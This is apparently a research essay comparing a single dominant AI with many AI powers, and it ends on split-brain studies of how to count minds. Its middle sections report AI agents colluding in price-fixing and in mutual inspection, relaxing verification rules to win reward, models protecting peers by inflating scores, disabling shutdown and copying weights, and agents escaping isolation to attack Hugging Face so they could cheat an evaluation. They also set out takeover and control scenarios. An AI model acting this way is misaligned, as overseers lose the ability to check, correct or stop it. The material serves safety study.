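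The example also assumes that the five systems are equally strong. Suppose instead that one has 40 percent of the total power, the others have 15 percent each, and disaster follows if the failed systems have more than half. Then it is enough for the strongest system and any one of the others to fail. The risk rises from 0.0086 to about 0.034, even though there are still five systems and each is as reliable as before. If one system had more than half of the power, the other four could not contain it.

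Making each system more reliable reduces the risk by a much larger proportion when several have to fail. If each of the five equal systems had a 5 percent chance of failing instead of 10 percent, the risk would fall from 0.41 to 0.23 if any one failure were fatal. If three had to fail, it would fall from 0.0086 to about 0.0012. Good defences would therefore make alignment research more valuable, as long as the systems' failures stayed independent.

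### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Five systems from five companies could still share a flaw. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random picks.

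Some of this agreement comes from shared origins. On the larger leaderboard, pairs with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, and pairs from the same company about 7 points more often, other things being equal. A buyer can't always tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

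More accurate models also agreed more often. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, even if they came from different companies. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. This is worrying because the systems most able to cause or prevent a catastrophe will be among the most capable. Part of the effect may come from mistakes in the answer keys, though, because two strong models that both answer a wrongly marked question correctly would count as sharing an error.

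Shared errors are especially harmful when one model checks another. Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models as judges and found that each overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company. They also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants received no interview when each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been independent.

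AI models' forecasting errors are even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar methods of training on human feedback and similar network designs are among the causes. By the formula for effective votes given earlier, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

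That probably exaggerates how similar the models' flaws are. If three perfect forecasters each gave a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, they would all be wrong by the same amount and in the same direction, even though none had made a mistake. Unforeseeable events raise the correlation between the models' errors in the same way.

Wrong answers are also only indirect evidence about dangerous behaviour. Two models could make the same factual error but respond very differently to an order to shut down. Accuracy tests therefore don't measure how likely models are to behave dangerously together, but they do make it hard to justify treating different companies' models as either independent or identical.

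### Would superintelligent systems act as one?

AI systems could also collude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has argued that people could not rely on superintelligent systems to police one another. If 20 such systems could all do better by cooperating than by fighting, he thinks it would be hubris to expect people to design a situation in which the systems fight.

Systems with different goals could still gain by joining forces against people. Suppose two systems each value controlling the universe at 1 and any other outcome, including people staying in control, at 0. If they overthrow humanity together and toss a coin to decide which of them takes over, each has an expected value of 0.5, so both prefer the toss to leaving people in charge. Only systems with almost exactly opposite goals would gain nothing from such a deal.

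Each system would still need a reason to trust the others. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to model one another's reasoning well enough to predict which will keep an agreement, and to cooperate only with those that probably will. People could not join these agreements on the same terms because they cannot predict a superintelligence that well. If they could, he argues, they could build one system that they knew would cooperate, and would not need several to watch one another.

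In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that perform particular tasks, instead of a single mind with its own goals. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he restates his argument that people can easily prevent collusion among superintelligent systems that answer questions. Collusion becomes harder as the systems become more numerous and diverse and more of them have opposing roles. For example, one system might propose a design while another is rewarded for finding faults in it.

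Having many AI systems could make plots easier to expose, because each plotter's share of the gain shrinks as more systems take part. Suppose a plot among n systems has a chance s of success, and the plotters would divide a gain of 1 equally. Each then expects to gain s/n. If the chance of success is 80 percent, two plotters each expect 0.4, but 20 plotters each expect only 0.04. People could persuade one of the 20 to report the plot with a much smaller reward, provided that it believed they would deliver it. Larger numbers don't help in this way if all the plotters have the same goal, because each then counts the whole gain as its own.

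Diversity also makes it more likely that at least one system reports the plot. If each of 20 systems independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If all 20 are copies that reason identically from the same information, the chance stays at 5 percent.

Drexler would also make it hard for the systems to coordinate. Operators could deny them a shared clock, so they could not easily act at the same moment. Operators could also save a system's state and run many offline copies, giving each a slightly different chance to cheat. A system that could not tell a test from a real opportunity would risk being caught every time it cheated.

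One objection is that a service able to do the hardest work would have to be so capable that it alone would raise the whole alignment problem. Drexler replies that his argument relies on limiting what each system does and whom it can contact, and doesn't require any system to be unintelligent. A more practical difficulty is that people want AI agents to remember past work, communicate freely and manage long projects, and these abilities make collusion easier for the same reasons that they are useful. A company that removed them might lose customers to one that didn't.

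Both sides agree that there is no formal proof that every group of superintelligent systems would collude. Drexler thinks critics would need something like a theorem to dismiss an otherwise promising approach, while Yudkowsky thinks people should not bet their survival on outwitting systems that are much smarter than they are. Yudkowsky's argument seems stronger for two or three very capable systems in open contact, and Drexler's for many systems with different information and little contact. The essay *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) predicts that AI systems will converge on something close to a shared goal, but only after a period whose length is hard to estimate, partly because developers will probably select against the skills this requires. In the meantime, people might have some bargaining power, which they could use to get some of their own values included in that goal.

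### Price fixing

Several experiments have tested whether today's AI systems collude, though none of these systems is superintelligent. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. Most of the agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The sellers faced a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which undercutting the others earned more immediately but high prices earned more in the long run. Patient agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit, and impatient agents short-term profit.

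| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simple learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

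Much of this supports Drexler. Collusion weakened when the agents had different aims or information, and almost disappeared with five sellers. But three sellers raised prices more than two did, so adding one more agent does not always reduce collusion. A difference in ability didn't prevent it either, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A society with one leading AI system and several weaker ones might therefore collude quite easily.

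Price fixing also differs from a plot to seize power. A seller can make money immediately by undercutting its partners, and can do so again in every round. Plotters might have to cooperate only once, and one that informed on the others would benefit only if people could protect and reward it.

### Inspectors that stop inspecting

AI systems can also stop checking one another without planning to. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents each complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log. A log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the agents can send each other only about 1,000, so the rules always require them to reject.

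However, the game does not reward them for following the rules. It gives an agent 10 points if its verdict matches whether the work was correct. The work was correct 87 percent of the time, so blind acceptance scores 8.7 points on average and rejection scores 1.3. Agents usually rejected at first. After the game had repeatedly marked their rejections as wrong, they began writing themselves notes that relaxed the rule, and then began accepting. Across ten models, this happened in 93.6 percent of runs.

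"Collusion" is a strong word for this, since the agents were adapting to a rule that they could not satisfy and that lost them points. But the result matters for mutual checking because an honest inspector loses more by insisting on evidence when the other agent is usually right, so the incentive to accept unverified work grows as agents become more competent. After Luo and colleagues trained a model to judge by the evidence it had received, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work fell from 65 percent to 1 percent. The training did not detectably affect how well the model did its own tasks. The trained agent also kept rejecting unverified work when its partner was an untrained agent that accepted it.

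Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used the same game to test what stops agents from accepting each other's unverified work once the habit has formed. When Cahyono told the agents that the rewards had stopped, pairs still did so in 56 percent of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97 percent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit completely.

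Replacing one agent reliably ended mutual acceptance of unverified work only if the rewards stopped too. Without rewards, a newcomer of the same model never accepted unverified work, although its partner often still did. Cahyono also tried newcomers from a different model while the rewards continued, and mutual acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. It appeared in 38 of 90 runs with new pairs that had the same mix of models. So using two different models as inspectors is not much protection when both get more reward for being careless.

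The best remedy was to let the agents send complete logs, which made honest checking possible. After that change, the agents that had been colluding accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

Communication can help agents collude as well as check one another. *Colosseum* (2026) tests whether agents collude without being told to when they can communicate secretly during simulated work, such as hospital or software tasks. According to Cahyono's summary of the findings, a private channel lets some agents form coalitions that gain at their team's expense. Agents that inspect others' work therefore need to communicate enough to examine it, but on channels that people can also read.

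### Do AI systems protect one another?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes AI systems that protected other AI systems without being asked. Researchers told a model about its past work with another AI agent, then gave it a task that could lead to the other agent's shutdown. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or tried to copy its model weights to another server. They did this more often, at rates of up to 99 percent, for agents that had cooperated with them, but they also did it for agents they recognised as uncooperative.

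*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated parts of the study with five models and found the same general pattern. It also tested four models with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and they protected the human about as much as they protected the AI agent. The models may therefore be reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI, rather than loyal to other machines. That would be less alarming than an alliance of machines against people, but a model that lies to protect a human colleague is still an unreliable inspector.

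### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them, so that they could cheat. Many of their tasks were impossible to complete honestly.

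More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that were already communicating when the attack began quickly joined it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. METR found that they joined partly because they thought it would help the group cheat, and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

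The incident is good evidence that developers should not assume agents are isolated just because they were meant to be. It also shows how badly copies of one model can fail to check one another, but it is much weaker evidence about how diverse systems would behave. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, identifies one internal OpenAI model as the main participant and estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. Most of the agents therefore had identical trained values, and they also had similar tasks and the same reason to cheat. If an argument for joining persuaded one copy, it would probably persuade another copy that read it, so the 700 agents' decisions to join were far from independent.

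The agents were not a random sample of copies either. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation, and many of those that found the others were already looking for a way to cheat. The investigation covered only about a week of activity, and METR could not question the main model. The records were so large that METR had to use AI to analyse them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken a small part in the incident. According to a passage from the report quoted on LessWrong, one AI analyst had understated another agent's deception, though METR had no specific evidence that this was intentional.

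Other experiments suggest that copies of a model and models from the same family coordinate more easily than unrelated models. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family were better at making matching choices without communicating. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) used the stag hunt, a game in which players win a large prize only if they all hunt the stag, and anyone who hunts it without the others gets nothing. Without communication, agents from four different model families never cooperated successfully, while groups that included models from the same family did so 52 percent of the time. Allowing each agent to send a single word raised the rate in those groups to 100 percent and greatly increased cooperation among the four different families. Differences between models may therefore do much less to prevent coordination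 once the models can communicate.

Some models may be unlikely to join in. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) measured how often agents coordinated through a shared memory when nobody had told them to. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 trials and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. Two models from the same company also differed, with Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinating in all 40 of its valid trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in only 2 of 50. The coordination was not an attack, and a model that ignores a shared memory might still join a plot for other reasons. But if such differences also exist for harmful behaviour, a mixed population would contain some systems that stayed out. That would stop a plot that needed every system, but not one that needed only some of them. About 500 of the agents that had been in contact before the attack on Hugging Face took no part in it, and it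 still went ahead.

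## Would either arrangement last?

Comparing the two arrangements by their early years could mislead, because one may turn into the other. If a world of many AI powers became a singleton after ten years, nearly everything afterwards would depend on what kind of singleton it was, however well those ten years had gone.

Suppose a plural world has a 2 percent chance each year of becoming a singleton. It will probably last for decades, but it has less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 200 years. If singletons never break up, even a small yearly chance of forming one eventually produces one. If singletons also had a 2 percent yearly chance of breaking up, the world would spend about half its time in each state. Anyone who favours a plural world therefore has to ask whether its yearly chance of becoming a singleton can fall towards zero, and anyone who favours a singleton has to ask what would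 hold it together.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely true than not. His main evidence is a long trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international institutions. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to form. A catastrophe could too, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

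The trend is less steady than this list suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up, and its members remain sovereign. Bostrom also mentions that cryptography could make central control harder. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, no number of centuries with power divided among many actors could refute the hypothesis.

AI could produce a singleton much faster than this trend would. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do AI research and build better systems, which then do the research faster. A small head start might grow into a decisive strategic advantage before anyone else caught up.

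Millidge's condition for this is that the leader's capability must double in much less time than its lead over the nearest rival. If both double at the same steady rate, then

leader's advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a two-week lead | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.03 times | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 1.05 times | 1.4 times |
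| One month | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| One week | 4 times | About 8,000 times |

The ratio stays constant while both sides keep the same steady pace, because the rival is always where the leader was three months earlier. It rises if the doublings speed up and falls if they slow down.

A leader eight times as capable as its rivals can dominate everyone only if it turns that capability into power before they catch up. Millidge thinks the quickest way would be a cyberattack that sabotaged the rivals' training. Winning elections or buying up the world's computer chips would probably take longer than a lead of a few months.

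A technological lead can be decisive in war. *The Free World Must Prevail* cites the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. If AI made military research 100 times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 25 years of ordinary progress, or two and a half years if research were only ten times as fast.

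In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue that even fairly gradual progress could let one project dominate. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. A calculation like the one above can go wrong because leads may shrink if AI speeds up copying and spying as much as invention, and because an army can't use a new weapon until somebody has built it in large numbers.

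### When a lead grows and when it fades

A lead might also become permanent without recursive self-improvement. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two rival economies. The leader's better AI encourages wider use, with strength ρ, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI, with strength β. Meanwhile the follower copies the technology, and the leader runs out of new places to use it. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the gaps in technology and in use would otherwise close, and hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

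β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

Suppose both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year, which makes the right-hand side 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead grows.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about 20 percent of them, the income gap between the leader and the follower closed in the long run, whether the head start was three months or two years. With a three-month head start and investment that adjusts quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of runs. In the remaining 34 percent, the gap was growing, but usually slowly. Across all simulations in this slower group, the leader was only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. Technology improved itself in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap.

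These percentages are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the self-improvement parameter evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero means a technological lead reinforces itself. Five-eighths of the runs therefore assumed the most important condition for dominance. The model also has only two economies, so no alliance can form against the leader.

One of the main reasons to expect several powers to remain is that weaker powers can ally against a leader. Suppose a leader has a strength of 3 and four rivals have a strength of 1 each. The leader can defeat any one of them but loses to all four together. Millidge compares this to strategy games with several human players, who usually notice when one player is pulling ahead and join forces to stop that player.

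The margin is thin, though. If one rival stays neutral, the sides are equal, and if the leader wins that rival over, it is ahead 4 to 3. The allies also have limited time to act. If the leader's strength relative to theirs grows by 20 percent a year, it will match all four combined in about 19 months. In ancient China, six states sometimes allied against Qin, the strongest state, but Qin repeatedly broke their alliances through diplomacy and had conquered all six by 221 BC.

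A balance can also last without being peaceful. Millidge notes that players in these games often end up in two evenly matched alliances that fight until the game ends. *The Polarity Problem* points out that people might gain influence by joining a coalition of AI systems, as small states do in international politics, but could also become civilian casualties in a long conflict between the systems.

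Slow or diminishing progress would give an alliance more time to form. Developers currently have to multiply their training resources for each equal improvement in how well a model predicts text. If a new model takes three to six months to train, a three-month lead is at most one generation. Chips and power stations also take months or years to build. These are reasons to expect a slower race if AI keeps improving in roughly the way it does now. But engineers can already change the software around a model much faster than they can retrain it, and a system that learned continuously might not need a separate training run.

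### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about most of this on a blog in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchanges. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, local explosion in one AI's abilities.

Yudkowsky thought a small team might build a program that could improve itself until it far outperformed the rest of the world. He thought intelligence could go far beyond the human level, because evolution had put the brain together haphazardly and neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. Hanson thought progress came from many small innovations spread across a large economy. He imagined a company called UberTool that would secretly use its tools to improve them until it could take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart's team,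 which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later.

Hanson also thought leads had become smaller over time. He said farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying them. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but needed trading partners, who soon learned its methods. Yudkowsky replied that the better comparison was the rise of human intelligence, which other apes could not copy.

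Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than people often remember. Hanson criticised the idea of an AI that goes from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that an intelligence explosion lasting two years would be enough for his argument. Hanson then pointed out that if people could see it happening after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought the developers might keep it secret for that long.

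*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later reviewed the predictions that could by then be checked and judged Hanson slightly more accurate. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to find it hard to use one another's improvements, but most of the field adopted the same kind of neural network and improvements spread easily. He had also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind of roughly human ability, whereas modern AI needed enormous computation. But he was right that AI would arrive before software copies of human brains, and that Cyc, a hand-written fact database Hanson admired, would not lead to general intelligence. None of these predictions directly tests whether an AI that can do its own research would get far ahead of everyone else.

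Evidence from 2026 comes closer to testing that. The small gaps between developers favour Hanson. In late November, according to Parekh, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December this lag was 93 days, or 177 days for the best American open-weight model. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, had extended the trend on one index and projected that the lag would vanish that day. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

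However, these comparisons cover only models the public can use. Parekh reports that OpenAI has an unreleased model that predicts text better than its public ones, by the company's own measure.

AI's growing role in research gives Yudkowsky's side more support than it had in 2008. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a research organisation that by mid-August used 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for each day of human work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's agents independently completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. OpenAI put the March figure at 23 percent.

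People still choose what to research, and agents still fail about three-quarters of the hardest coding tasks that Udinmwen describes. OpenAI also expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to increasingly limit progress. So far, AI is speeding up a large company's research, not advancing alone. Yet Parekh calculates that OpenAI's measure of prediction improved about fifteen times as fast in 2026 as in the three years before. More computing power may explain much of that, and the measure is a poor guide to how useful a model is.

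Together, these findings make a steady lag less reassuring. If rivals stay three months behind while everyone's progress speeds up, the difference in ability grows. The laboratories' closeness makes a singleton unlikely at last year's pace of progress, but it might not if capability started to double every week.

### Could one become many?

A singleton could also break up, most simply because of distance. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so a ruler on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply. For an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, that would feel like more than 8,000 years. So a distant settlement would have to govern itself. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, as Millidge expects, Earth might be unable to retake a settlement that rebelled.

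The singleton could send out copies that share its goals and so don't need supervision. If the copies kept learning, though, their trained values could drift apart, which can't happen with copies of a current model. Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose goals would survive a billion successive changes to its own program. For a 99 percent chance of that, each change must have no more than about a one in 100 billion chance of altering the goals. Error-checking can make file copying that reliable, but nobody knows how to do the same for learning.

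Conflict could also start within a singleton. If people controlled it, they might fight over who would succeed its ruler, as Alexander the Great's generals did. If AI systems ran it, a group of them might stop obeying. In July 2026, OpenAI found that some of its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service in which they ran. OpenAI could still turn these agents off, but owning every copy of an AI system evidently doesn't guarantee control of them.

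However, a singleton could watch its members far more closely than any past empire could, and it could forbid settlements beyond its reach. Bostrom's suggestion that surveillance might make a singleton permanent is therefore most plausible for one that stays on Earth, and the history of collapsed empires is weak evidence against that suggestion. A singleton that stayed on Earth to keep control would give up most of the universe's resources.

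### The cost of getting there

Moving from one arrangement to the other could do more harm than either arrangement itself, particularly if, as Bostrom fears, someone tries to create a singleton by force. In the debate, Hanson told Yudkowsky that many people would see an attempt to build an AI to take over the world as "an act of war against them", however kind its designers meant it to be. Yudkowsky answered that his design would draw on the values of all humanity and not impose its programmers' own, but a rival government could not easily check that.

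Suppose a nuclear-armed state values its independence at 100 and permanent subjection at 0. It values the likely result of attacking the AI leader's data centres now, including the danger of a wider war, at 40. If it thinks waiting carries a 70 percent chance of subjection, waiting is worth only 30, so it attacks. It would rather wait if the chance were below 60 percent. The leader could promise to treat the state well, but nobody could enforce the promise once the leader had won. The state might therefore attack even if the leader never intended to dominate anyone.

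The breakup of a singleton could be just as dangerous, because each faction might inherit part of its arsenal. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four countries, and three of them gave theirs up within five years. Outside powers helped with money and security assurances, but there would be no outside powers to help if a singleton broke up.

### How much is open to choice

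In the debate, Yudkowsky distinguished three situations. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if developers keep their discoveries secret. In the second, one developer will dominate if developers keep their discoveries secret, but not if they share them. In the third, progress comes in such large jumps that somebody will be able to take over no matter what the others do. He thought AI belonged in the third.

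Choices about sharing and competition matter most in the second situation. Hanson's warning about "total tech wars" also applies there. If rivals believe that the winner will take everything, they stop cooperating, and their secrecy can make the belief come true. In the third situation, people could still decide whether to continue towards the jump, who would reach it first and what that developer's AI would do with its power. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world, though it may have had too few to succeed.

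The 2026 evidence on how easily developers catch up fits the first or second situation better than the third, but it comes from a period when people still directed the research. Some of the people in charge say they want to keep it that way. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* quotes Altman as saying, "We do not want to be the only company." Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026) found no formal agreement to slow down, only plans for the government to vet new models and for a body to set common standards.

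Slowing one activity may also shift resources to another. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power it used for one kind of training on them fell by 59 percent in a week. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. A limit that covered only some models or laboratories might do little to slow the overall pace.

Many safety measures would also affect the number of powers. Better computer security makes it harder for a dangerous AI to sabotage its rivals, but also harder for a well-meaning AI to stop dangerous ones. It therefore favours a world of many powers, whether or not anyone intends that. A follower that speeds up to close the gap also makes domination less likely, but leaves less time for safety work.

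People may have to choose between the two arrangements early. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own before trying to restrict the leader's technology and hardware. When technology improved itself, even the strongest restrictions prevented only 12 percent of the hundredfold gaps that would otherwise have occurred.

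## What do unified and distributed minds teach about the comparison?

A million copies of one model under one owner and a society of a million independent AI systems could run on the same machines and do the same amount of computation. So we can't distinguish "one system" from "many" by counting running programs. Similarly, we can't count the minds in a brain by counting its parts. A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, none of which is a person, yet most people are confident that it belongs to one mind.

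A system can be "one" in at least three ways. Unity of consciousness means that a single subject has all the experiences. *The Unity of Consciousness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of a driver waiting at a red light who feels the warm steering wheel and hears a song on the radio as parts of one experience. If the driver only felt the wheel and a passenger only heard the song, nobody would have the combined experience. Unity of information means that whatever one part of a system detects is available to the other parts for reasoning, speech and action. Unity of agency means that the parts act on one set of goals and decisions.

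A system can have unity of agency, information or consciousness without the other two. A spy agency pursues a single policy but deliberately keeps most of its staff from knowing what the rest know. A smoker who wants to quit is one conscious subject with conflicting goals. The distinction matters for AI because unity of agency affects whether one part can resist another, and unity of information affects whether one part can notice another's mistake. Whether switching off a copy harms anybody depends mainly on consciousness.

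### Split-brain patients

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began testing people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy. This bundle of nerve fibres joins the two halves of the brain, and *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of the callosal projections* puts the number of fibres in humans at about 200 million. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere usually controls speech. The experimenters could send a word to only one hemisphere by flashing it to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move.

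Patients could read aloud a word that appeared on the right. When a word appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but they could pick out the matching object with their left hand. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog", draws a fire with the left hand, and never reports a hot dog.

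One patient, Joe, seemed to play a guessing game against himself. After a digit appeared on his left, he guessed it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him. But de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain* that he may have known the digit and only had trouble saying it.

Other abilities survived the surgery. Patients behave normally in daily life and report feeling unchanged. They can tell whether a light has flashed anywhere in view, and where, and can answer in words or with either hand. Most can't compare two shapes on opposite sides of their visual field, but they can judge whether two sloping lines, one on each side, would join up if extended.

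Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook account more directly in *Split brain* (2017). Their two patients couldn't compare pictures across the two halves of their visual field either. But they recognised objects on both sides well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. This remained true when the patients were highly confident, which the researchers took as a sign of conscious perception. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

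Gazzaniga and others suspect that one hemisphere can give the other hints, for example through tiny movements of the eyes or face. Deeper nerve connections, which surgeons leave intact, might also carry some information. Bekir and colleagues, who include Gazzaniga, then tested four new patients. In one test, an experimenter touched one of the patient's fingers, and the patient indicated the spot with either the same hand or the other one.

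| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct with the same hand | Correct with the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The first three patients showed the classic disconnection. TJ said she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand with its thumb. Some results come from only three or four trials, and the tasks differed from those Pinto's patients did, so both sets of findings could be correct.

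BT's remaining fibres mainly connect areas for vision, so the researchers expected him to fail the touch tests, but he did as well as someone with an intact brain. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres of patients like BT remains widely coordinated. BT's brain had about six years to reorganise after surgery, so a narrow connection may be enough only if there is time to adapt.

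All these tests measure unity of information, but the dispute is about unity of consciousness. In their joint review, de Haan and colleagues agree that the evidence can't yet show whether a split brain contains one conscious subject or two. They propose asking patients to choose secretly among four options by imagining different things, while a scanner reads each hemisphere's choice. Two independent choosers with no preferences would agree about a quarter of the time. Frequent disagreement would be good evidence of two decision-makers, but someone who thinks one subject can have unconnected experiences might still not accept that there were two minds.

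### Must there be a whole number of minds?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought this question might have no answer. Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, considered the possible counts and rejected each of them. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, sets out the argument in four parts:

1. Perhaps only the left hemisphere has a mind. But if it stopped working, we would not regard the patient who remained as an unconscious machine.
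2. Perhaps there are two minds. But the patient's behaviour is too well integrated in ordinary life.
3. Perhaps there is one poorly integrated mind. But it would have to attend to two tasks at once without any awareness of doing both, and it is hard to imagine what that would be like.
4. Perhaps one mind becomes two during the experiment. But the experiment changes nothing in the structure of the brain.

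Nagel concluded that split-brain patients have no whole number of minds. He thought the difficulty of counting minds might extend to everyone, because ordinary brains are highly but not perfectly integrated. One weakness in his argument is that he ruled out the alternatives as implausible, and several philosophers have since accepted one of them. Tim Bayne, for example, defends a "switch" model, in which a single stream of consciousness moves between the hemispheres as attention shifts.

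A more radical alternative is partial unity. Suppose a patient sees "tax" with one hemisphere and "able" with the other while feeling afraid. The fear might be unified with each visual experience even though the two visual experiences are not unified with each other. The streams would then overlap, and counting them as one or two would be arbitrary. Critics reply that each stream could contain its own fear, and the two fears could feel the same. It is hard to see what experiment could distinguish one shared fear from two identical ones.

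In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Derek Parfit (1987) uses split-brain cases to question whether persons are as fundamental as we assume. He imagines a patient looking at a screen that is red on one side and blue on the other. Asked which single colour is visible, the patient writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. Parfit thinks the patient has two streams of consciousness, and he asks what unifies the experiences within each stream, such as seeing red and moving one hand. It can't be that they belong to the same person, because the experiences in the other stream belong to that person too.

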